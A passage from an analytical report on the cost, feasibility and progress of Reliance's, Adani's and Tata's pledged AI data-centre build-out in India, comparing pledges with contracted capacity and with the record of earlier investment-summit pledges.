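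Recent estimates of the cost of building a data centre in India, excluding computers, range from $5 million to a little over $9 million per megawatt. Both ends of this range come from Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* (2026). Vinish Bawa of the accounting firm PwC India estimated $5 million to $7 million, excluding land and computing hardware. Manish Gangwar, a professor at the Indian School of Business, estimated Rs 65 crore to Rs 90 crore for an AI-ready site, including power and cooling.

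Other estimates are close to these. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s data-centre allure costs at least a third lower*, cited the Japanese bank Nomura's estimate of $6 million to $7 million, compared with $10 million to $14 million in the US and Europe. The property consultancy Anarock (2026) put the average at about $7 million. Adani's budget for Visakhapatnam, Rs 70 crore to Rs 75 crore, is towards the lower end of Gangwar's range.

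Adding chips multiplies the cost of a data centre by about four. Gangwar estimated that servers and networking add Rs 200 crore to Rs 300 crore per megawatt if the site is filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bernstein, an American broker, had put the worldwide cost at about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia's figure at the time was $50 billion to $60 billion, but Bernstein thought this was probably a forecast for later, more expensive chips.

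Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the successor to Blackwell, have since arrived. Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn, said a gigawatt of data centre capacity using them would cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Server racks account for about $32 billion of that.

The table converts rupees at 95 to the dollar.

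| Estimate | Date | Cost per MW | Chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, in Business Standard | November 2026 | $5 million to $7 million | No |
| Nomura, in Dhruvaraj | September 2026 | $6 million to $7 million | No |
| Anarock | First half of 2026 | About $7 million | No |
| Adani, for Visakhapatnam | July 2026 | Rs 70–75 crore ($7.4–7.9 million) | No |
| Gangwar, in Business Standard | November 2026 | Rs 65–90 crore ($6.8–9.5 million) | No |
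| Gangwar, in Business Standard | November 2026 | Rs 265–390 crore ($28–41 million) | Yes, Blackwell |
| Bernstein, worldwide | November 2025 | About $35 million | Yes, Blackwell |
| Foxconn, worldwide | Mid-2026 | Up to $47 million | Yes, Vera Rubin |

Building costs may well rise before the pledged money is spent. The Indian rating agency CareEdge Ratings reported in March that data centre costs had risen by 50% to 70% over the last few years because of more expensive land, advanced cooling and investment in renewable energy. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* puts the premium for liquid cooling at only 7% to 10% in the US.

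### What Adani's $100 billion covers

Adani's pledge works out to about $33 billion per gigawatt if it covers only the 3 GW of growth, or $20 billion if it covers all 5 GW.

The $33 billion figure is consistent with the cost of a data centre full of Blackwell chips, which would mean Adani was buying the chips for nearly all its new halls. But at Visakhapatnam the customer supplies the chips, and Modern Power Systems includes servers in the $150 billion expected from other companies.

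The $20 billion per gigawatt is well over twice the estimated cost of a building alone and much less than that of a fully equipped one. Adani might be planning a mixture of equipped and empty buildings. At $7.5 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW of buildings would cost $37.5 billion, leaving $62.5 billion for servers and networking. Gangwar's range for that equipment comes to between $21 billion and $32 billion per gigawatt, so the remaining money would equip 2 to 3 of the 5 GW.

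If Adani bought no chips, $100 billion would pay for about 13 GW of data centre buildings, far more than it has promised. The surplus of about $60 billion is unlikely to be for solar and wind farms, because Adani announced another $55 billion for those. Some of it could go on substations and power lines for the campuses, but they are very unlikely to need that much.

It is also possible that Adani worked backwards from an industry rule of thumb. Its $250 billion "ecosystem" divided by 5 GW is $50 billion per gigawatt, the bottom of Nvidia's range. At Gangwar's rates, servers for 5 GW would cost $105 billion to $158 billion, a range that includes the $150 billion from other companies. But Adani would still be paying $20 billion per gigawatt for buildings and power equipment.

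Adani's planned spending per gigawatt is also high compared with other Indian plans. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Centre H1 2026 Update* (2026) lists a plan by the data centre company AirTrunk to invest $30 billion in 5 GW by 2030, or $6 billion per gigawatt. AirTrunk would build the same capacity as Adani for less than a third of the money. Colt and RMZ plan to spend $21 billion on 1.25 GW at Visakhapatnam, or about $17 billion per gigawatt. AirTrunk's budget can only cover buildings, but it is unclear whether the Colt and RMZ budget, like Adani's, covers more than that.

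### What Reliance could build

Rs 10 lakh crore is Rs 10,00,000 crore, so dividing it by Gangwar's cost per megawatt gives the capacity directly.

| Assumption | Cost per MW, Rs crore | Calculation | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bring all the chips | 65 to 90 | 10,00,000 ÷ 90 or 65 | 11.1 to 15.4 GW |
| Reliance buys chips for half the capacity | 165 to 240 | 10,00,000 ÷ 240 or 165 | 4.2 to 6.1 GW |
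| Reliance buys all the chips | 265 to 390 | 10,00,000 ÷ 390 or 265 | 2.6 to 3.8 GW |

The first assumption is the least likely, since Reliance has said it is already deploying Nvidia GPUs. The second is plausible if the company rents some buildings to companies such as Meta and keeps others for its own AI services. All three are consistent with the "multi-gigawatt" description in its annual report.

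Reliance's pledge could pay for India's entire data centre expansion over the next three years. The property company JLL expects the country to need about the same sum, $110 billion, to grow from 1.6 GW to 6 GW by 2029, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026). IT equipment would account for $88 billion of it, electrical and mechanical systems for $18 billion, and construction for $4 billion. JLL's average of $25 billion per gigawatt is below Gangwar's range for a full AI site, probably because many of the new halls will hold ordinary servers.

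Several things could reduce the capacity Reliance gets. If a fifth of the money went on solar farms, batteries and power lines, the all-chips estimate would fall to between 2.1 GW and 3.0 GW. Replacing worn-out or outdated servers would cost Rs 2 lakh crore to Rs 3 lakh crore per gigawatt, or 20% to 30% of the pledge. Since servers make up about three-quarters of the cost, a further 10% rise in the dollar would raise the rupee cost of each megawatt by 7% to 8%.

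At the same rates, the buildings and power equipment for the first 120 MW at Jamnagar would cost Rs 7,800 crore to Rs 10,800 crore. Filling the buildings with Blackwell chips would bring the total to between Rs 31,800 crore and Rs 46,800 crore, about as much as Reliance's capex on all its businesses from April to June.

### India's capacity now and in 2030

Most counts from mid-2026 put India's operating capacity at 1.6 GW to 1.8 GW. The government's and JLL's figures are at the lower end. Cushman & Wakefield counted 1,789 MW and the property company Savills counted 1.8 GW, according to Indian Infrastructure's *India’s data centre capacity additions grow 59 per cent in H1 2026* (2026). The counts differ partly because some firms include only space for rent, while others also include the sites that cloud companies build for themselves.

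Forecasters disagree much more about 2030. The investment bank Axis Capital expects 3 GW to 3.6 GW, according to Times of Oman's *India's data centre capacity may reach 3-3.6 GW by 2030* (2026). The highest forecast is 12 GW, from the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, which thinks more than half of that will be for AI (Indian Infrastructure, *India’s data centre capacity to reach 12 GW by 2030*). The official estimate of 8 GW (Prokerala, *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030*, 2026) and the rating agency Crisil's estimate (Prokerala, *India's data centre capacity set for 5-fold surge by 2030*, 2026) are in between.

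| Forecaster | Where reported | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Axis Capital | Times of Oman | 3 to 3.6 GW by 2030 |
| CareEdge, rented space only | CareEdge Ratings | About 4 GW by March 2030 |
| Cushman & Wakefield | Cushman & Wakefield | About 5.6 GW by 2030, if everything planned opens |
| JLL | Prokerala | 6 GW by 2029 |
| Nomura | Dhruvaraj | About 7 GW by 2030 |
| Crisil | Prokerala | About 7.5 GW by March 2030 |
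| Indian government | Prokerala | Nearly 8 GW by 2030 |
| Wood Mackenzie | Indian Infrastructure | 12 GW by 2030 |

Adani's extra 3 GW and the 2.6 GW to 3.8 GW that Reliance could fill with chips total 5.6 GW to 6.8 GW. Adding that much would more than quadruple India's present capacity, though not until the 2030s. At an even pace, the two groups would have to open roughly 670 MW to 840 MW a year. The whole industry added 387 MW in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Rubix cited in Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to quadruple to 6.5 GW by 2030* (2026).

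Some forecasters evidently don't expect the largest sites to be ready by 2030. Cushman & Wakefield expects 3,860 MW of new capacity, but only about 230 MW (6%) outside India's seven main data centre cities. Neither Jamnagar nor Visakhapatnam is among the seven, so the forecast can't include a gigawatt at either. Only 509 MW of the total was under construction in the middle of the year.

Crisil is more optimistic about Visakhapatnam. It expects the city, together with Mumbai and Hyderabad, to get three-quarters of 6 GW of new capacity, which leaves about 1.5 GW for everywhere else, including Jamnagar, Chennai and Delhi. If Crisil is right, Reliance will have to do most of its building in the last three years of its plan.

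Officials also based their forecast on less money than ministers announced in February. The government's September factsheet listed about $70 billion of investments under way and $90 billion of announced projects. The total of about $160 billion is less than Reliance and Adani together pledged, so officials probably left out much of the two pledges when they estimated how much capacity would open by 2030.

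### Electricity and water

Reliance's promised 10 GW of solar power could support about as many AI servers as the pledge would buy. In a model of American AI data centres, the research group Epoch AI assumes that servers use 71% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other equipment add 14% to that. A gigawatt of servers would then draw about 0.81 GW around the clock. If solar panels average a quarter of their rated output, meeting that demand would take 3.2 GW of panels, so 10 GW would be enough for 3 GW of servers.

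That is an average over the year, and the panels produce nothing at night. Reliance would need enough batteries, or a large enough grid connection, to run the servers overnight. India's heat also increases the power that data centres need. CareEdge found that conventional Indian data centres draw 1.5 to 1.9 times as much power as their computers use, compared with 1.14 in Epoch's model. Even at 1.5, the same panels would support only 2.3 GW.

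For India as a whole, the grid is a bigger constraint than generation. CareEdge said generation was not an immediate concern, but substations and transmission lines were inadequate, and it expected India to build only about a third of the new lines planned for FY26. Deloitte estimated that data centres could reach 2.5% to 3% of national electricity demand. That is a small share, but it would be harder to supply because the demand would be concentrated in a few places.

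Crisil calculated that by FY30, data centre capacity could equal about 80% of current peak electricity demand in Visakhapatnam, 60% in Mumbai and 20% in Hyderabad. A grid company can't supply an extra 80% without new power lines, which often take longer to build than the data centre. Wood Mackenzie concluded in *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026) that reliable power had overtaken land as the industry's main constraint.

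Reliance and Adani are better placed than most to power their data centres because both build their own solar farms and Adani also runs transmission lines, while a company with only land and a customer must wait for the grid. This is probably the best engineering argument for taking their plans seriously.

Water is a more local problem. Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which saves electricity but uses water that households and farms also need in dry months. CareEdge warned that AI would need more advanced cooling while several big cities were already short of water. Operators can recycle wastewater or use closed cooling loops that lose very little water, though this usually raises their electricity bills. Coastal sites can desalinate seawater, which also takes power.

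### Chips from the United States

A gigawatt of Blackwell servers contains more than 400,000 GPUs. Bernstein priced a rack of 72 GPUs at about $5.9 million, including its share of the building, so $35 billion buys roughly 5,900 racks. Reliance would need 1.1 million to 1.6 million GPUs to fill 2.6 GW to 3.8 GW with these servers, compared with the 38,000 GPUs the IndiaAI Mission has obtained.

The government has budgeted Rs 4,563 crore for the mission's computing over five years, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). At Gangwar's rates, that would be enough to build and equip a data centre of 12 MW to 17 MW.

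"Sovereign" computing in India would still depend on the United States for these chips, its most expensive part. American companies design nearly all of them, and the US government can restrict their export. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries, including India. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. A future US administration could introduce a similar rule, and an Indian company with a seven-year plan cannot fully protect itself against that. It could order chips early, but they would then age sooner.

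Reliance and Adani will also compete for chips with much bigger American buyers. Adani can leave some of this problem to tenants such as Google, which buy or design chips for data centres worldwide. Reliance can do so only in the buildings it rents out.

### Who would use the capacity

India has a good case for more data centres. CareEdge counted 1.2 MW of capacity per million internet users, compared with a world average of 5 MW. India has about a billion users, so matching that average would take around 5 GW. That would require a little over 3 GW of new capacity, roughly half of what Reliance and Adani might build between them.

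Current demand is much lower. JLL found that customers took up 101 MW in the first half of 2026, over 20% more than the first-half average of the past three years. At that rate, the market would need about 15 years to fill 3 GW. Big cloud projects accounted for 82% of the space, according to Dhruvaraj. Cushman & Wakefield said that Indian businesses still made relatively little use of the cloud and that heavy AI computing was at an early stage.

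The two property firms disagree on how much space is empty. JLL put vacancy at a record low of 2.8%, while Cushman & Wakefield put it at 14.9% for rented space, with rates above 25% in Hyderabad, Chennai and Bengaluru. Cushman & Wakefield attributed Hyderabad's empty space mainly to older buildings unsuited to AI. That would make the city's high vacancy less worrying for new sites, but it would also show how quickly data centres can become outdated.

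Long-term contracts are a stronger sign of future demand. Crisil said customers had already committed to nearly half of the 6 GW of capacity it expects by March 2030, and that contracts now last 15 to 20 years, up from 10 to 12. Most of those customers are hyperscalers. Under such a contract, the hyperscaler bears the risk that Indian businesses adopt AI slowly, rather than the data centre's owner.

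India's low building costs matter less for AI sites than for ordinary data centres. The saving of $3 million to $8 million per megawatt is large for an ordinary data centre, but only about a tenth to a fifth of the cost of a site full of AI chips, which cost much the same everywhere. Cheap electricity also saves little. In Epoch's model, a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, of which electricity is about $0.6 billion, so halving the price of power would save less than 4%.

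### The tax holiday to 2047

The February 2026 budget proposed that foreign companies selling cloud and AI services to customers abroad from Indian data centres pay no Indian tax on that income until 31 March 2047. Without such a rule, a foreign company that puts servers in India risks being taxed there on part of its worldwide business, and the tax could easily exceed what it saved on construction.

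The tax holiday doesn't cover sales inside India. According to Cushman & Wakefield, a foreign provider must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays the normal taxes. Dhruvaraj reported a further measure, a 15% "safe harbour" for foreign companies that use a data centre owned by a related Indian company. If the Indian company reports a profit of 15% on its costs, tax officials will accept the price the two companies charge each other.

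The tax holiday most obviously benefits Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Indian data centre landlords, particularly Adani and Tata, gain indirectly because foreign companies have more reason to rent from them. Reliance also gains when it rents to a foreign cloud company, though it is less clear whether Meta would qualify, since it mainly runs its own apps. Reliance gets no tax break on AI services it sells itself. An Indian cloud company exporting services from India would still pay tax on its profits, unlike Google.

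JLL credits the policy with attracting over $50 billion of foreign commitments. Google, Microsoft and Amazon announced their combined $67.5 billion before the budget, so the policy can't have prompted those pledges, although it may make the companies more likely to spend the money. AirTrunk announced its $30 billion plan afterwards, so the policy is more likely to have influenced that one.

States also offer their own incentives. Andhra Pradesh, where Google is building, lets eligible projects choose between a refund of state sales tax on equipment and a 10% subsidy on plant and machinery. It negotiates special terms for projects above 50 MW. These benefits go to the company that builds the data centre, whether Indian or foreign, so they help Adani more directly than the national tax holiday does.

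### Compared with American spending

US technology firms were expected to spend more than $630 billion in 2026 alone. Reliance and Adani together pledged $210 billion over seven to ten years. Spread evenly, their pledges come to about $26 billion a year, roughly 4% of the US firms' expected spending for 2026.

The pledges by Google, Microsoft and Amazon come to about $14 billion a year for India, including Amazon's warehouses. That is only about 2% of the $630 billion that American technology firms expected to spend in the year. The money presumably comes out of that total, so it would be wrong to count it on both sides of the comparison.

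If all $630 billion went into AI data centres at Bernstein's figure of $35 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 18 GW in a single year. Some of the money will go on other things, but even half would buy 9 GW, which is more than the Indian government expects India to have in 2030.

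## What has been contracted and built since the summit

By early December 2026, Reliance, Adani and Tata had about 710 MW of new data centres under construction or agreed with a named customer, roughly a tenth of the capacity their pledges imply. More than half of the 710 MW is for Google, under a plan that predates the summit. Reliance has since signed Meta as a tenant, but it will almost certainly miss the first deadline Ambani set for its own data centre.

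### The first 120 MW at Jamnagar

On 30 October, two months before the deadline for the first 120 MW at Jamnagar, Reliance's chief financial officer, V Srikanth, was asked where new capital spending would go over the next 12 months. He said Reliance was completing 44 MW, which would take another four to six months, according to Reliance Industries' *Webcast & Transcript* (2026). That would put completion between the end of February and the end of April 2027. He said the company was also "thinking about another 120-megawatt", but that this would take some time.

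Srikanth didn't name a site, and his answer is ambiguous. More likely, the 44 MW is the first part of the promised 120 MW, and the rest has no date. It could instead be the last part, with the other 76 MW already running, but Reliance would surely have told analysts if it had opened 76 MW of AI computing. Even if the 44 MW is the last part, the project would finish late.

The chip figures in Reliance Industries' *Transcript- RIL AGM- 19 June 2026* (2026) support this. Akash Ambani said the first fleet, of Nvidia GB300 chips, was equivalent to more than 75,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that the industry often uses for comparison. He said the fleet could grow to more than 200,000 H100-equivalents once the whole 120 MW was running. If power use is proportional to computing capacity, the first fleet needs 45 MW, almost exactly the capacity Srikanth said was nearly ready.

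The number of physical chips is much lower than 75,000. Bernstein's estimates for Blackwell servers imply that 44 MW would power about 19,000 GPUs, so Reliance seems to be counting each one as about four H100s. Its comparison is for inference, which means running finished models. The GB300 can do very low-precision arithmetic that the H100 can't, and this helps most with inference, so the same fleet would probably count as fewer H100s for training.

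It is also unclear where Reliance's first chips are. Akash Ambani spoke in June as if the company was already installing them, but the 44 MW won't be finished until 2027. Some may be running in an older data centre, or he may have been describing an order that had only begun to arrive, and any chips in storage are losing value.

A delay of two to four months would be normal for a data centre. The first stage has also shrunk from 120 MW to 44 MW, which is the bigger change. Reliance had promised shareholders that 120 MW would be working by December, but by late October Srikanth was describing 120 MW as something the company was thinking about, which suggests the project was still waiting for a final investment decision.

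These are all Reliance's own statements, but the finance chief's October statement is fairly credible because he had little reason to understate progress to analysts. He also said the group's capital spending had been almost flat in recent quarters, which is consistent with a small first stage.

### Solar power for the site

Reliance's solar farm in Kutch is meant to power Jamnagar. At the end of October, Karan Suri, who works on the company's new energy business, told analysts that panel installation was on track to begin after the monsoon and that development work had picked up, but added, "I will not say that the first module has gone." He expected the transmission connection in the first quarter of 2027, with the necessary panels in place by then. He did not name the project, but he was presumably talking about Kutch.

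Reliance can make enough panels. Suri said its factories could now produce more than 6 GW a year. By the earlier estimate of 3.2 GW of panels for each gigawatt of servers, 44 MW of servers would need about 140 MW of panels, which is less than two weeks' production at full capacity.

Supplying solar power at night will be harder. Suri expected the battery-pack factory to open and cell production to begin during 2027. To run the first servers around the clock before then, Reliance will need to buy batteries elsewhere or use another power source. This needn't delay the opening, since a data centre can run on ordinary grid power, but the first 44 MW may well open without the all-solar supply that Reliance promised.

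### The Meta lease

On 10 June 2026, Reliance and Meta announced an agreement for a 168 MW data centre at Jamnagar. Reliance will design, build and run it, and supply its renewable power and network connections. Reliance promised to deliver it within two years, or by June 2028, according to Reliance Industries' *Reliance and Meta to Develop AI-Enabled Data Centre in Jamnagar, Gujarat* (2026).

Meta (2026) confirmed that it would lease the 168 MW, with options to expand, and called the site its first AI data centre in India. Meta will pay the full cost of the energy and water. Reliance is supplying the power, so part of that money should go to its energy business, and it will not lose money on the lease if electricity prices rise. The cooling system will use desalinated seawater, so it will not compete with farms and households for fresh water in a dry part of Gujarat.

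The 168 MW is additional to Reliance's own 120 MW. Akash Ambani promised the 120 MW nine days after the Meta announcement, with a different deadline and Reliance's own chips. In October, Srikanth said a project for "one of the hyperscalers", almost certainly Meta, was "in addition" to the 44 MW and the next 120 MW. Reliance would provide the building, electricity and telecoms, and the hyperscaler would pay for the GPUs.

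Anshuman Thakur, Jio's head of strategy, told analysts in July that all 168 MW will come online at once, according to Reliance Industries. He would not give an exact date, which he called commercially sensitive, but said the schedule was much faster than had been traditional for data centres in India. Because no part of the site will open early, outsiders will have few chances to check progress before 2028 unless they visit or Reliance reports on the construction.

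The lease is much better evidence than Ambani's speech, mainly because Meta has to plan its servers and network around the building. A customer in that position would normally insist on compensation for late delivery, although neither company has published the terms. If Meta fills the site with Blackwell-class chips, they would cost roughly $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion at Gangwar's rates, about three times the cost of the building. Meta would be unlikely to plan on that scale if it expected its landlord to fail.

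The companies did not disclose the rent, the length of the lease or what Meta would owe if it withdrew. A 15-year lease with heavy exit charges would be worth far more to Reliance, and to any bank lending to it, than a five-year lease that Meta could leave cheaply. Thakur expected the project to "get scaled up a lot more", but Meta can decline to use its option to expand.

Meta invested $5.7 billion in Reliance's Jio Platforms in 2020, and the two groups have a joint venture selling AI tools to Indian businesses, with an initial investment of Rs 855 crore, according to Multibagg AI. These ties probably helped Reliance win the contract, so the deal is weaker evidence that other hyperscalers will come to Jamnagar. But the ties are unlikely to explain the whole deal, because the chips for 168 MW could cost about 40 to 60 times the joint venture's initial investment.

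At the same time, Meta announced nearly 1 GW of clean energy contracts to match its electricity use with renewable generation. They cover 837 MW of solar and wind projects by CleanMax and 88 MW by Fourth Partner Energy, in several Indian states but not in Gujarat. The contracts do not add to the 168 MW of data centre capacity.

The lease also fits poorly with the "sovereign" computing that Ambani promised in February. Reliance said the data centre would serve Meta's global infrastructure, including its core business and AI. About four-fifths of the 212 MW that Reliance has nearly finished or leased out is for an American company. Meta's rent could help pay for Reliance's own halls, but the lease does little to relieve the shortage of computing for Indian start-ups that Ambani described at the summit.

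### Reliance's second gigawatt

Reliance also has an MoU with the government of Andhra Pradesh for a 1 GW AI data centre, which would be a twin of the one in Jamnagar. Outlook Business' *After Google, Reliance Plans to Set Up 1-GW AI Data Centre* reported that the chief minister, Chandrababu Naidu, announced it at an investment summit in Visakhapatnam, along with a plan for 6 GW of solar panels to power it.

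The project is almost five times the size of everything Reliance has nearly finished or leased out at Jamnagar, but much less firm. Srikanth's October answer about the next year's spending covered 332 MW, including the 120 MW that Reliance was still considering, so it did not include a second gigawatt. Reliance could still build in Andhra Pradesh later, but for now the MoU mainly shows that the state wants the project and that Reliance wants the option to build it.

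### Google's campus at Visakhapatnam

The largest contracted capacity is at Visakhapatnam, where AdaniConneX has an order to build the first 400 MW of Google's planned 1 GW campus. Google has announced the start of construction on the wider hub. Google, AdaniConneX and the state government have all publicly backed the project, and Google has an incentive to get the buildings finished because it will supply the chips.

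AdaniConneX's financing was less settled. In July, Adani's chief financial officer described what the venture expected to borrow, not loans it had signed. A lender would want to know what happens if Google delays moving in.

The other 600 MW is less certain and belongs in the MoU category. Google's spending plan runs to 2030, so the later phases could be several years away and still be on schedule.

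The 400 MW is about 13% of the 3 GW that Adani intends to add to its data centre platform. Adani estimates that construction would cost up to $3.2 billion, or 3% of its $100 billion pledge, even if it counts the money from banks and EdgeConneX. This is a start, but Adani had the Google partnership before it made the pledge, so the construction is better evidence that it can complete a data centre for a major customer than that it can find customers for the remaining capacity.

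Microsoft and Flipkart are the best candidates for tenants, but Adani gave no capacity for either in its announcement, so their projects can't be added to the total. Microsoft has separately pledged $17.5 billion for India, which makes it a plausible tenant, though it could spend that money in its own buildings or with another landlord. If Microsoft announced a lease with a capacity and a delivery date, as Meta did for Jamnagar, this part of Adani's pledge would be much firmer.

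### Tata's customer and Tata's land

Tata has OpenAI as a customer for 100 MW of data center capacity and has land in Hyderabad for up to 1 GW, but it has not said that OpenAI's capacity will be built there.

OpenAI's capacity may well go to Hyderabad. TCS allows 18 months for construction. Counted from September 2026, that would put the opening of the first halls there around March 2028, or later if HyperVault still needs a grid connection or permits. OpenAI could get its 100 MW sooner only if Tata builds faster than it expected or uses another site.

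The agreement still counts because both the customer and the builder announced it, but it is weaker than the Meta lease, which has a site and a deadline. Plans for the rest of the Hyderabad campus are less firm, since TCS could use the land for other buildings or sell it.

### How much of the pledged capacity is firm

The table shows the firmest stage each project had reached by early December 2026. The last column lists who has publicly confirmed that stage, since a customer's confirmation is better evidence than the builder's word alone.

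| Project | Capacity | Stage | Expected date | Publicly backed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance's own data centre, first stage | 44 MW | Nearing completion | February to April 2027 | Reliance |
| Reliance's own data centre, next stage | 120 MW | Under consideration | "Some time" | Reliance |
| Reliance for Meta, Jamnagar | 168 MW | Customer contract | By June 2028 | Reliance and Meta |
| Reliance, Andhra Pradesh | 1 GW | MoU | Not stated | The state's chief minister |
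| AdaniConneX for Google, Visakhapatnam | 400 MW | Order placed; work has begun on the hub | Within Google's plan to 2030 | Adani and Google |
| Rest of Google's campus | 600 MW | MoU | Within Google's plan to 2030 | Google and the state |
| Adani with Microsoft and Flipkart | Not stated | Press release | By 2035 | Adani |
| Tata for OpenAI | 100 MW | Customer agreement | Not stated | TCS and OpenAI |
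| Tata, Hyderabad | Up to 1 GW, possibly including OpenAI's 100 MW | Land secured | Depends on demand | TCS |

The 44 MW, Meta's 168 MW, Google's 400 MW and OpenAI's 100 MW add up to 712 MW. The pledges imply 6.6 to 7.8 GW: 2.6 to 3.8 GW from Reliance if it buys all the chips, 3 GW from Adani, and about 1 GW from Tata. The pledge total doesn't count Google's campus separately because Adani is building much of the firm part of it.

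The 712 MW would increase India's operating capacity by about 40%. Jamnagar and Visakhapatnam account for 612 MW of it. That is more than the 509 MW that Cushman & Wakefield counted as under construction in its mid-year forecast, which covered mostly other cities.

At least for Reliance, the share of the money is smaller than the share of the capacity. At Gangwar's rates, equipping Reliance's first 44 MW with chips and putting up Meta's building would cost Rs 22,600 crore to Rs 32,300 crore, or 2% to 3% of the Rs 10 lakh crore pledge. Adding the next 120 MW, also with chips, would raise that share to between 5% and 8%.

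Reliance is less than ten months into a seven-year plan, so it would be unfair to expect much more yet. If it can build a large data centre in two years, it could sign contracts as late as 2030 and still finish in time. But it would have to build much faster after Meta's building opens in mid-2028, when less than five years would remain. To reach even 2.6 GW by March 2033, it would need to complete about 500 MW a year, equivalent to three data centres the size of Meta's, and fill them with its own chips.

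Morgan Stanley estimated that Reliance might spend $12 billion to $15 billion on AI infrastructure over the next few years, including a 1 GW data centre at Jamnagar, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ambani May Line Up $12-15 Billion AI Bet at Reliance*. That is 11% to 14% of the $110 billion pledge, and it would pay for a full gigawatt only if customers such as Meta supplied most of the chips. The projects Reliance has started or signed so far look much closer to Morgan Stanley's estimate than to the pledge.

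## What became of earlier pledges of this kind

Companies have usually spent less than a fifth of the money they promised at Indian state investment summits. Reliance and Adani are much stronger than the typical investor at those summits, and both have finished very large projects. But Reliance's 2021 clean energy plan is at least two years late, and Adani's 2026 pledge overlaps with its 2022 pledge of a similar amount.

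### State summits and the meaning of "implemented"

Gujarat launched its Vibrant Gujarat investor summit in 2003, and several other states now hold their own. At the eighth Gujarat summit, in January 2017, Chief Minister Vijay Rupani said the state had implemented 80% of the MoUs from earlier summits, according to ICSF. That month, Das and Umarji wrote in *Gujarat Summit numbers do not add up* that state officials worked hard to claim a higher implementation rate with each summit.

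Gujarat's own socio-economic report gives a much lower rate. By 31 March 2017, less than three months after Rupani spoke, companies had completed fewer than half the projects from the summits up to 2015, The Federal reported.

The rate depends heavily on what officials count. The same report covers 15,356 industrial projects, worth Rs 14.3 lakh crore, that businesses proposed in filings between 1983 and July 2017. They had completed 41% of the projects, but these accounted for only 19% of the money. Including projects still under way, at their full budgets, raises the figures to 69% of the projects and 70% of the money.

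The gap is even wider for a more recent group of MoUs. Gujarat's industries minister told the state assembly that companies had commissioned 32,801 of 55,860 projects, or 59%, according to Free Press Journal's *Vibrant Gujarat Summit 2024*. The projects had a combined budget of Rs 9.45 lakh crore. *Investment summits*, in the National Herald, a newspaper linked to the opposition Congress party, cites a September 2023 assembly statement that companies had invested Rs 21,557 crore, or 2.3%, against MoUs that also totalled Rs 9.45 lakh crore.

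If both figures describe the same projects, the average completed project cost about Rs 66 lakh, or less than $100,000, while the average pledge was about Rs 17 crore. Companies had evidently finished mostly small projects. But they had signed these MoUs only one to two years earlier, and a large factory takes longer than that to build, so 2.3% is too low to treat as a final rate.

A completion rate based on the number of MoUs mostly reflects small projects. At the 2017 summit, small and medium-sized firms accounted for 18,533 of the 25,578 MoUs. Gujarat Samachar's *What picture do the investment figures paint for the Vibrant Gujarat Summit?* reports that over 20,000 MoUs in education involved no investment. Carrying out one of these would still raise the state's completion rate.

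Gujarat Samachar reports an official claim that 70% of 75,362 MoUs had been commissioned or implemented, but says investors had dropped about 35% and had yet to start another 20%. Those shares add up to 125%, so they can't all describe the same MoUs.

Renewable energy projects are a closer comparison for data centres, since they also need land, grid connections and large loans. Companies signed 559 renewable energy MoUs at Gujarat's summits from 2003 to 2017, according to Madhyamam. They later dropped 307 and commissioned projects under 105. They invested 7% of the promised Rs 5.48 lakh crore. Some of the MoUs were many years old, so a lack of time does not fully explain the low rate.

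| Projects | What counts as carried out | Share of projects | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, industrial filings, 1983 to 2017 | Completed | 41% | 19% |
| The same filings | Completed or under way | 69% | 70% |
| Gujarat, renewable energy MoUs, 2003 to 2017 | Commissioned, or money invested | 19% | 7% |
| Gujarat, MoUs from 2021 and 2022 | Commissioned, or money invested | 59% | 2% |

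Other states have similar records. In Madhya Pradesh, investors had spent Rs 3.47 lakh crore of the Rs 30 lakh crore proposed since 2007, or 12%, according to a minister's answer in Free Press Journal's *Investors’ Summit*. ThePrint reported that Karnataka might convert about half of its commitments at best, and that in some years it had turned fewer than 10% of MoUs into projects. The state's industries minister said an investment could take two years or longer to materialise.

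The available rates for Uttar Pradesh, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu are based on Industrial Entrepreneur Memorandums, which companies planning a factory file with the central government whether or not they attend a summit. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, puts the conversion rate of these filings at 13% in Gujarat, 11% in Uttar Pradesh, 8% in Maharashtra and 5% in Tamil Nadu. Using figures from a study by the economists Swaminathan Aiyar, Bibek Debroy and Laveesh Bhandari, Scroll.in calculated that investment in 2010-11 averaged about 6% of the sum proposed across the states studied and was 8.5% in Gujarat.

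A state with a low conversion rate can still attract a lot of investment. According to the Cato article, Tamil Nadu is one of India's top destinations for investors, while Uttar Pradesh, with more than twice its conversion rate, attracts little. If businesses file many speculative plans, the rate will fall even if they also build many factories. Similarly, a 10% rate for the summit pledges would make them a very poor forecast of the size of India's data centre expansion, but the expansion could still have succeeded.

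National Herald reports that India's national auditor has not examined the Gujarat summits. The rates therefore depend on figures from ministers and state departments, who have a reason to choose a favorable definition.

### Reliance's factories and its phone network

At Reliance's shareholder meeting in June 2021, Ambani announced that the company would invest Rs 75,000 crore, then about $10 billion, in clean energy over three years. Most of the money was for four factories at Jamnagar that would make solar panels, batteries, fuel cells and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to extract hydrogen from water).

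The three years ended in mid-2024. Two years later, only Reliance's solar factory was running, and only in part. Ambani told shareholders in June 2026 that its cell and panel lines had produced nearly 1 GW of panels, according to FinTech BizNews. Reliance was still working towards producing 20 GW a year and making everything from the raw polysilicon to the glass. It had received all the equipment for the first phase of the battery factory, which Ambani expected to open "this year". The electrolyser factory was not yet open, and he did not mention any progress on fuel cells.

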